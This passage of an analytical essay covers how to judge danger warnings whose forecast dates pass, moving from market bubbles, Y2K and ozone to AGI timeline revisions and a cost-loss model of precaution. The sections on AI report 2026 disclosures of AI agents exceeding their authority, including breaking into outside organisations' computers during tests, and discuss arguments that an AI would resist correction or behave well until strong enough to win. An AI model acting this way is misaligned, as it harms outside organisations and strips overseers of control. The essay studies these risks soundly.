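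Suppose a critic expects a crash within a year and the year passes without one. How this affects the estimated danger depends on what the price did in the meantime. If it levelled off, the quiet year is evidence against a crash. If it kept climbing until the run-up reached 150%, the estimated danger has increased, much as it does for a patient who survives one dose of a drug and then takes a larger one. The further rise is then a reason to take the critic more seriously, although people usually cite such rises to mock critics.

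But these figures don't support warnings of a crash that give no deadline. Nearly half of the run-ups went two years without a crash. Share prices fall by 40% every so often for many reasons, so a critic who waits long enough will almost always see such a fall and can claim to have predicted it.

### The year 2000 problem: a certain date and a disputed danger

In all the cases so far, the date was the weak part of the warning. The date of the year 2000 computer problem, however, was known decades in advance. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900. Nobody knew how much would break, and forecasts ranged from wrong dates on invoices to failures of power grids and banks.

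Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on the day. Nearly all failures were expected on or soon after that date, so they weren't simply late, apart from some faults that would appear only when software ran its month-end or leap-day routines. This left two explanations: the repairs had worked, or the danger had been small.

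The fault certainly could cause harm. After the date changed, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff noticed only months later. Some of the women wrongly placed at low risk went on to have babies with the condition.

We can estimate how much harm the Y2K repairs prevented by comparing those who made them with those who didn't. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States or Britain, and many small firms everywhere decided to wait and fix whatever broke. These countries and firms also had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that this is strong evidence of overspending, since fixing the most important systems and repairing the rest only when they failed would have done nearly as well for far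 less money.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the countries that did little also depended less on old computer systems. They started late, so they could use tools and lists of faults that others had paid for. Many of their programs also came from suppliers who had already corrected them for customers in richer countries. Suppose 1% of the firms that prepared had a serious failure, compared with 5% of those that did nothing. Preparing seems to have saved four firms in every hundred. But if suppliers had corrected the software of half the firms that did nothing, and those firms also failed at a rate of 1%, then 9% of the other half must have failed. Preparing would then have saved eight firms in every hundred instead of four.

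Even so, spillovers of this kind can't easily explain why the worst forecasts failed. If unrepaired computers had been about to shut down power grids, some of the less prepared countries should have had serious blackouts, and they didn't. On 2 January 2000 a careful observer should have concluded that the fault was real, that repairing the most critical systems had been sensible, and that the predictions of general collapse had probably been wrong. It's still debatable how much of the remaining money was wasted, because nobody left the computers at a comparable group of firms unrepaired.

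### Ozone: modelling the world that took no action

Scientists can't observe what would have happened without a global treaty, so they have to model it to learn what the treaty prevented. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

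Scientists were confident of the chemistry but much less certain how much ozone would be lost. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and only 2% to 4% in 1984. A sceptic could reasonably have said then that the danger was fading. The next year, British scientists reported that October ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on particles in very cold clouds. The harm came earlier than forecast, which was the opposite of Ehrlich's error.

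Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in 1987 and later tightened it to a near-total ban. Newman and colleagues, in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), ran a model in which CFC production instead kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, 17% of global ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By the 2060s, summer sunburning radiation in northern mid-latitudes has more than doubled.

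These figures depend on the 3%. Some countries had already banned CFCs in spray cans, and rising rates of skin cancer might have led others to act without a treaty. The 67% is therefore an estimate of the harm if nobody had ever responded, the comparison that most favors the Protocol. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) relied less on distant projections. In *Quantifying the Ozone and Ultraviolet Benefits Already Achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, they estimated that without the treaty the ozone hole over Antarctica would already have been 40% larger by 2013.

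Such models deserve more trust than someone's assurance that their own warning averted a disaster, because scientists can feed them the actual emissions and check the results against the ozone that satellites measure. In 1987, scientists used aircraft to take measurements inside the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest. After the treaty, chlorine in the stratosphere peaked and began to fall, and ozone loss stopped getting worse. There is no comparable evidence for the year 2000 problem, since nobody could have used a model of the world's software to find out what January 2000 would have been like without the repairs.

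### What an observer could have known

On the day a date passed, an observer could in most of these cases have found out whether whatever was producing the danger was still there:

| Warning | Source of the danger | Its state when the date passed, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Parkfield | Strain on the fault | Still building |
| Attack on the Netherlands | German plans and troops | Still in place |
| Tokai | Strain since 1854 | Still building, with no date to pass |
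| Famine | Population outgrowing food | Food per person rising |
| Price run-ups | Prices far above their earlier level | Visible in the price each day |
| Year 2000 | Two-digit dates in programs | Repaired in most important systems |
| Ozone | Chlorine from CFCs | Peaked and fell after the treaty |

An observer using this check would have kept the instruments running at Parkfield in 1993 and stopped expecting Ehrlich's famines in 1980. The check would also have distinguished both cases from ozone, where a known action had removed the cause and scientists could measure the result. It works less well for the year 2000 problem, because knowing that the programs had been repaired doesn't show how badly they would have failed otherwise. It also can't supply a probability. The strain under Suruga Bay remains, but two respectable models still give different chances of a great earthquake within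 30 years, one about 35% and the other about 80%.

The forecasters' own words would also have helped. Bakun and Lindh published the doubts about their range alongside it, so a careful reader could have discounted the 95% figure. Sas and Ehrlich did not allow for being wrong. Sas had a good source and Ehrlich had a bad model, so an observer could not have judged which to believe from their confidence alone.

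These cases don't show how often a danger is real when its forecast date is missed, because people remember them for making good stories. Sas is famous because the Germans eventually invaded. An attaché who spent the same winter warning of an invasion that never happened would probably be unknown. Ehrlich is famous partly because he was so wrong. Anyone can pick one of these cases to support or dismiss almost any new warning.

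The choice of Parkfield was itself biased. Jackson and Kagan argue that the model of regular, repeating earthquakes rests largely on selected data that may be misleading because they were taken out of context. If one stretch of fault in 50 has regular earthquakes by chance, a seismologist who examines 200 stretches will find about four that do, and will want to put the instruments there.

The set of 40 price run-ups comes closest to avoiding this problem. Greenwood and colleagues chose them by a fixed rule that did not depend on what happened next, so the list includes the 19 that did not crash within two years, most of which nobody remembers as bubbles. A similar list for earthquakes, wars and famines would have to include every serious warning made in a given period, including the forgotten ones.

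## The dispute over AI forecasts and AI danger

Many people who warn that AI could do enormous harm also give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though definitions differ. When the dates move later, critics say the warnings have failed, and the people who gave the warnings reply that the danger never depended on a date. We can't settle this by looking at what happened, as we can with Parkfield or Ehrlich's famines, because most of the dates are still in the future.

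### Seventy years of dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and they still can't. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions were much like those of amateurs and like older predictions that had already failed.

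The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the failure of past forecasts doesn't show that AI is impossible. He was right, and the chess computer, for example, came decades later than predicted. But the failures should have made people slightly less confident that AI would ever arrive. Suppose someone in 1965 was 90% sure that machines would match people one day, and thought that if they did, it was equally likely to happen before or after 1985. When 1985 arrived without such machines, that person should have been about 82% sure. Being more confident than that would have required new evidence, such as progress in the machines.

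### What "AI 2027" predicted

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called "AI 2027". In it, AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. They pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by early 2028. If their goals conflict with ours, they could act against people as early as 2030.

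The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, the most likely year. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* the day it came out. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and other team members' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because, Alexander admitted, it would have been annoying to change. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

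The mode of a forecast often comes earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. This forecaster can correctly call 2027 the most likely year and still be 80% confident that AGI won't arrive that year.

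A scenario also contains many details that its authors don't expect to come true together. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they tried to choose the most likely version of each big development and then had to fill in specifics. He recalled putting the chance that AI would adopt the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The warning won't be refuted just because AI turns out to have other goals. But readers shouldn't find it more probable because the story is detailed, a mistake that Tetlock's experts made with their scenarios for Canada.

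### From 2027 to 2034 and back

During 2025 the authors moved their dates later. Lifland corrected errors in the group's forecasting model, and Kokotajlo wrote in November that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In January 2026 several newspapers presented his revised forecast as a delay to the end of the world. The Guardian's story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the date for fully autonomous coding had moved from his team's original 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who had rethought the timeline for humanity's end.

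AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that such stories had confused several different numbers. The stories compared the old mode with a new model output, the date the group's computer model gives with every setting at its middle value. The group doesn't simply adopt that output. In January, Lifland's own median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was about a year and a half later than the model's date, while his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier. The website also showed the output for Lifland's settings by default, and the stories presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The group conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

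If we compare medians with medians, for one person and one milestone at a time, the changes look like this:

| Date of the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
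| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AGI here means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is a lower bar, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Medians move later as time passes without AGI, but nine months can't explain shifts this large. Even the forecaster with an unknown hazard rate, whose median moves two years later for each year without AGI, would have moved by only a year and a half. So Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed their minds about the speed of AI progress, as they said.

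In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed their earlier change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, making the dates for both milestones about a year and a half earlier. Much of their evidence came from METR, which measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but after seeing new models and a new version of the test, they decided it was doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one new model that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one.

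By August they had a second method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that these programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. He estimated that an automated coder would arrive when the speed-up reached 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder's arrival in May 2028. A fuller version of the model, combined with other evidence, brought his median to November 2027.

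The result depends heavily on the starting point. METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from that figure, with the same doubling time, the calculation gives spring 2030. He was encouraged that extrapolations from speed-up, task length and company revenue all gave him similar dates, but he chose the inputs for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

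Lifland's range remained much wider than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo put a 90% chance on an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland put the same chance on one by October 2070. If there is still no automated coder in April 2030, that will favour Lifland's forecast, which gave that outcome nearly five times the probability Kokotajlo's did. But since August the forecasts have applied only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters say they had been unclear about this before, and some had explicitly assumed it while their published material implied otherwise. If governments or companies slow the work down, the forecasts will go partly untested, as the fusion planners' forecasts did when the funding didn't arrive.

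The reprinted January story still gives 2034. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an author wrote that the group had contacted each publication it criticised and that only one had replied, to deny that anything was wrong. Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder falls in 2027 again, which matters for any reader who takes the 2034 date as evidence against the danger. There was no such reversal over those eight months in the news about AI's goals and how well people can control them.

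Over a longer period, the forecast dates have moved much earlier, whereas the date in the joke about fusion keeps receding. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, though the AI Futures Project inferred the first two from the probability he had given for AGI by 2040. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021.

### A forecast in two parts

In its June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, treated whether AGI will arrive and when as separate questions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for the year this would happen, if it does, was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

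It would be easy to report this as "experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050". But 2050 is only the midpoint of the timing distribution, so the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, half of the 80%. The total reaches 50% only when 62.5% of the timing distribution has passed, at some later date that the two published figures don't determine. (The product is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

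The institute's two-part forecast and Kokotajlo's median can't be compared directly either. His forecast didn't require a panel to agree that AGI exists, and experts could argue about that for years after an AI met his definition. Neither forecast gives the probability of harm.

### Who was too slow?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that the general public and superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated AI most. He found that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies had expected progress slightly too early, and he concluded that it would have been reasonable to assume that anything they promised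 within six months would take six to 18.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
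| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | "AI 2027": $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it on two measures. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the proof.

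Scoring December forecasts in October introduces the bias towards early events that Lehmann found on Metaculus. For example, Todd's prediction that revenue would reach $225 billion may prove too high, but he can't count it as a miss yet. The largest errors are too big for this bias to explain, but they aren't independent, because one general acceleration could cause them all.

The forecast period also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts that overestimated that year's progress, and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much as a result. It also explains why a benchmark score can't be directly converted into a date for AGI. Some people expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others expect fast progress on benchmarks but think it is weak evidence of how close AGI is. A record score should change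 the first group's dates much more than the second's.

"AI 2027" has graded its own scenario, and in August it judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But it also found clear misses: the Chinese government had not consolidated the country's AI projects, and AI had become less prominent in the chosen opinion survey than predicted. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. AI's abilities have so far arrived faster than their consequences, which is another reason not to infer a date for harm from a date for AGI.

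### Arrival and harm are two events

A warning about AGI involves at least two uncertain predictions, that someone will build it and that it will then do great harm. If the harm requires AGI, its probability is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. Suppose two people both give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with the same median date, but one puts the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at 5% and the other at 50%. Their overall estimates are 4% and 40%, and we could not use evidence about the arrival date to determine which of them is right about the harm.

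Published estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Elon Musk has put it at around 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20%. Some of these estimates refer to extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton adds that anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". The estimates have no dates, and it is often unclear whether they are conditional on AGI arriving.

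Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before 2100. They think that if it does, there is a 10% chance it will arrive in the next year and a 20% chance it will cause a catastrophe. If that year passes without AGI, their confidence that it will arrive before 2100 falls from 90% to 89%, and their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 18% to 17.8%. Most of the disagreement about danger is over the 20% estimate, which doesn't change when a year passes without AGI.

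AI can also cause harm before AGI exists. Criminals can misuse a system that is far worse than humans at most work, and an AI agent with access to important computers can damage them by mistake. A sceptic who is right that AGI is decades away could therefore still be wrong about the risk from AI in the next five years.

But the danger depends partly on the date. If AGI arrives soon, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, and governments have less time to agree on rules. Suppose someone is certain that AGI will come and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it comes before 2035 and 10% if it comes later. If they put the chance of AGI before 2035 at 60%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 22%. If new evidence lowers that 60% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 16%, even though their beliefs about what early or late AGI would do haven't changed.

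The extra years help only if people use them, and a dam's owner who puts off repairs gains nothing from them. They could also make things worse if companies accumulate so much computing power that later AI improves more abruptly. Still, one author of "AI 2027" blamed haste for part of the danger. The forecast dates had moved by years since 2022, but when asked in the discussion of the January post how the estimate of doom had changed, the author said that mostly bad news from politics and mostly good news from technical research had roughly cancelled out. The author now expected AGI to come with more haste and less room for error, but also saw steady progress in understanding what happens inside AI systems.

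### Whether missed imminence discredits the warnings

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's "AI czar", said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review, quotes both men. By December, Krishnan was writing that "timelines keep expanding", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*.

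They had some evidence, since forecasters who had thought about AGI for years were moving their dates later. A government that had rushed through a law because it expected AGI in 2026 would have had reason to feel misled. Some loss of trust is fair, because a person who has exaggerated the speed of AI may also have exaggerated other things.

But no widely cited date had passed. "AI 2027" had more than a year to run, and the forecasters behind it had never been confident of 2027. A disappointing product is evidence about the speed of AI progress. That evidence soon changed, and by April 2026 the same forecasters were shortening their timelines. These revisions could do little more than change how long people had to prepare, since if longer timelines had refuted the danger in December, shorter ones should have restored it in April.

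Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete's interviewer that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". In *Human Compatible* (2019) he had argued that a machine pursuing a badly specified goal will resist correction, and that greater ability makes this worse. His reasons don't depend on any forecast date. They may be wrong, but showing that would require studying how AI systems acquire goals and respond to correction.

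The same defence works less well for "AI 2027". In that scenario the United States and China cut corners on safety because they are racing, and AI research speeds up too quickly for people to keep control. If progress were slow and the race never happened, much of that route to disaster would disappear. "AI 2027" could still argue that the danger is real on Russell's grounds, but it would need to say so and give the probability that remains. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, told the same interviewer, "Thank God we have more time", a relief that makes sense only if the date matters to the danger.

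### Thirty years and an easy call

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes an argument that doesn't depend on an exact date. She says that claiming human-level AI might arrive within a few decades used to take courage, and cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 in defense of a chance of more than 10% by 2036. At the time, "short timelines" meant 10 or 20 years, and people who held them argued that research and international agreements would take that long to prepare. People who now expect AGI in 20 years have long timelines by current standards, but they accept what people with short timelines were arguing for in 2016.

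She told Obsolete's interviewer that if AGI were possible even within the next 30 years, many people should be working on it. Moving the forecast from 2028 to 2031 hardly affects this argument. It does depend on whether AGI is dangerous enough to justify the work, and whether work done now would be useful for systems in 2050, which might be very different. A commenter on her post adds that timelines have shortened mainly among people in technology. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed. This may be because they knew little about AI, or because AI forecasters underestimate what physics involves.

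Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that the date of superintelligence is hard to predict but the outcome is easy to predict, just as we can't say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in hot water but know that the ice will melt. The title is conditional and gives no date, so years that pass before anyone builds superintelligence are not evidence against it.

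The hospice doctors were in that position, but they had a long record of earlier patients, and nobody has watched a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on a theory of how training produces goals, and the difficulty of predicting the date is no evidence that this theory is right. Other people who expect AGI much sooner than most are less certain of the outcome. A reader suggested that "AI 2027" treats controlling AI as more feasible than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because AI might itself help with the research, and one of the paper's authors called this a reasonable summary. "AI 2027" agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on a good deal about timing but disagrees with them about the conditional probability.

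### Accusations of crying wolf

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI, wants society to work much harder on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who said AGI was two or three years away gave AI companies free publicity, made them richer and persuaded the American government that it had to have their technology. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive", and writes that even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time.

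Marcus's argument has two parts. The first is that the forecasts of early dates were badly wrong. The AI failings he listed in summer 2025 included basic errors in reasoning, chess and counting, and he found it unbelievable that developers would solve them all within 24 to 36 months. That period runs until the middle of 2028, so it is too early to judge. But Todd's scores so far are not in Marcus's favour, and Todd notes that Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". A critic who wants forecasters to lose credibility for predicting progress too early should accept losing some for predicting it too late.

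The other part, about the audience, could be true even if every warning was reasonable, because listeners may hear "2027" and ignore the word "likeliest". The January headlines show how easily this happens. How much people discount later warnings is a question for experiments on false alarms. Marcus doesn't show that warnings caused the flow of money into AI, rather than useful products or the companies' own promises, and these causes would be hard to separate. A loss of credibility affects whether people will listen to a warning, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

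Anyone who accuses forecasters of crying wolf should identify a warning that predicted a particular harm within a set period, and show that the period passed without that harm. Critics often cite demands for regulation instead. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, gave no date. Hinton said the same year that AI might become smarter than people in five to 20 years, so his forecast doesn't expire until 2043.

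A clearer test will be Anthropic's forecast of AI of roughly this power by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the forecast to be clearly proven wrong by the middle of 2027, while noting that some of the company's wording implied a probability above 50% and that other statements were less definite. If the forecast fails, Anthropic will have made a mistake about when the technology would arrive, not raised a false alarm about what it would do, although listeners may not make the distinction.

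### Doubts that don't depend on dates

Some critics would doubt the danger even if AGI were due tomorrow. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for them to answer. They have a financial interest in the question, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but the charge of unfalsifiability in their title is serious. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, good behaviour today is compatible with both danger and safety. People who believe in such an AI therefore need to name a warning sign in advance, like the cracks in the dam. A delay in AGI's arrival is a poor sign to choose, because AGI could be delayed whether or not they are right.

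El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises the chain of reasoning behind both "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This is a better way to argue against a danger than disputing its date, since a weak link lowers the probability whenever AGI comes. But he describes both works as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade, although Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date and "AI 2027" disclaims certainty. His objections to individual links also need regular checking. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought that AI had begun to speed up AI research by more than a negligible amount, which is an early form of one link, though far from an intelligence explosion.

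Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, calls any probability of doom a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. According to Transformer, they later clarified that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, and that "things would not be normal at all" if people developed and deployed strong AGI in the next decade. Their reassurance therefore depends partly on the change being gradual. Shorter timelines should worry them more than they would worry someone who thinks even a sudden AGI would be easy to control.

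### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond what anyone had authorised, in some cases by breaking into the computers of outside organisations during tests. These incidents provide evidence about danger that no timeline can. They show that agents exceed their authority in practice, not only in thought experiments, and that this can happen without AGI.

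How much the incidents should raise our estimate of the danger depends on how likely they would have been anyway. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that people will be unable to control much more capable AI, and that if so, incidents like these were 90% likely by now. They could also have been likely even if people will keep control, because new software always has faults and companies make mistakes in setting up tests. If they were 60% likely in that case, our estimate should rise from 20% to 27%. If they were only 30% likely, it should rise to 43%. People who agree on every detail of what the agents did can still disagree about these probabilities.

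An agent that breaks rules to finish a task also wouldn't necessarily want power or resist being switched off. The companies found and stopped these incidents, which may mean that people can correct such faults as they appear, or only that today's agents aren't yet good at hiding them. More capable agents could be more careful about following their instructions or better at getting round them. To find out which, researchers would have to record how often agents exceed their authority for a given amount of use, and whether that rate falls when developers try to fix the problem. A count of incidents alone would rise because more people were using agents.

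## Acting on a danger whose date is unknown

The owner of a dam may know enough to repair it without knowing when it would break, but may not know enough to decide whether people should leave the valley next year. How much the date matters to a decision depends mostly on how long the protection lasts and how much harm acting too early would do.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth its price when

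p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the shepherd boy, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is then $60/$600, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

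The probability of a danger has to cover the same period as the protection against it. Villagers who guard the flock for one night need to know the chance that a wolf will come that night, but if they build a fence that lasts 20 years, they need to know the chance that one will come at any time in those years.

### Repairing the dam or leaving the valley

Suppose a break in the engineer's dam would cause a loss of 1,000. The owner can pay 60 to repair the fault permanently or 40 to evacuate the valley for one year, and either measure would prevent the whole loss. The table shows the expected loss that each would prevent. In the discounted figures, a loss counts 3% less for each year it lies in the future.

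| Situation | Prevented by the repair (cost 60) | The same, discounted | Prevented by evacuating for the next year (cost 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 700 | 520 | 35 |
| At the start, if every possible date were ten years later | 700 | 390 | 0 |
| After ten quiet years | 540 | 460 | 54 |

At the start, only the repair is worth its cost. It would still be worth it if the engineer's dates were all ten years too early, because it would cost 60 and prevent a discounted loss of 390. The dates would have to be more than 70 years too early to change that. An error about the danger matters more, because the discounted loss would be less than 60 if the chance of a break within 20 years were below about 8%. The sceptic who put that chance at 5% would therefore leave the dam alone.

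Evacuation is also worthwhile after ten years without a break, because the risk for the next year has risen to 5.4%, even though the chance that the dam will ever break has fallen to 54%. It is worthwhile from the fifth year onward, when the yearly risk first passes 4%.

Evacuation is still not a good substitute for the repair. Even if the owner emptied the valley from year 5 until the dam broke or the 20 years ended, the expected cost would be more than 500, including the risk of a break in the first four years. After ten quiet years, evacuation makes sense if the repair would take a year and people need protection in the meantime.

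An owner who compared the repair with only one year's risk would make an expensive mistake. The repair costs 6% of the loss and the chance of a break in the first year is 3.5%, so the owner would put off the repair until year 13, when the yearly risk first passes 6%. By then there would have been a 42% chance of the dam breaking.

### How long the protection lasts

People can often decide on lasting measures, such as building codes, sea walls and vaccines that give lifelong immunity, without knowing when the danger will come. The resident of Parkfield could do so when bolting a house to its foundations. Evacuations, school closures and military alerts protect people only while they continue, so a mistake about the date can waste all the money spent on them. This made Oster's warnings hard to use even for an official who trusted him.

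A measure can count as lasting without being permanent. If the repair held for only two years, it would still prevent an expected loss of 70 and cost 60. If it held for one year, it would prevent an expected loss of only 35, and the owner would do better to save the money.

The three advisers who each gave the dam a 35% chance of breaking within ten years can also agree on the repair, since 35% is far above the 6% needed to justify it. They disagree about evacuating next year, which would require a yearly risk of 4%. The adviser who is certain the dam will eventually break puts that risk at 4.2%, while the other two put it at 3.5%. The owner can start the repair without settling which of them is right.

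### Whether to wait for more information

Waiting can be worthwhile if the owner might learn something that would change the decision. Suppose a year-long survey would show for certain whether the fault will ever break the dam. By waiting for the result, the owner could avoid paying for an unnecessary repair, but the dam might break during the survey.

Waiting costs the owner 75 on average, ignoring discounting. Of this, 35 comes from the chance of a break during the year and 40 from the chance that the survey shows the repair is needed. Repairing at once costs only 60, so the owner shouldn't wait. If the repair cost 600 instead, waiting would cost 434 on average and would be the better choice.

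The date matters here even though the repair is permanent. If the engineer could rule out a break in the first ten years, the owner could survey the rock at no risk and pay an average of 42 for the repair. But a vague feeling that the break is probably far off isn't enough to justify waiting. Without a survey, postponing the repair for a year saves only the interest on 60, or about 1.8, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a break that year is below about 0.2%.

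### Right about the bubble and ruined anyway

An investor who expects a share price to fall can sell the share short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. In the earlier example, where a share rose from 100 to 130 and then fell to 78, a short seller who sold at 100 and bought back at the end would make 22. But when the price reached 130, she would be down 30. If she had only 25 to cover her losses, her broker would have closed her position when the price reached 125, and she would have lost everything. With 40 she could have waited and made the profit. (This ignores fees and the safety margin that a broker would demand.)

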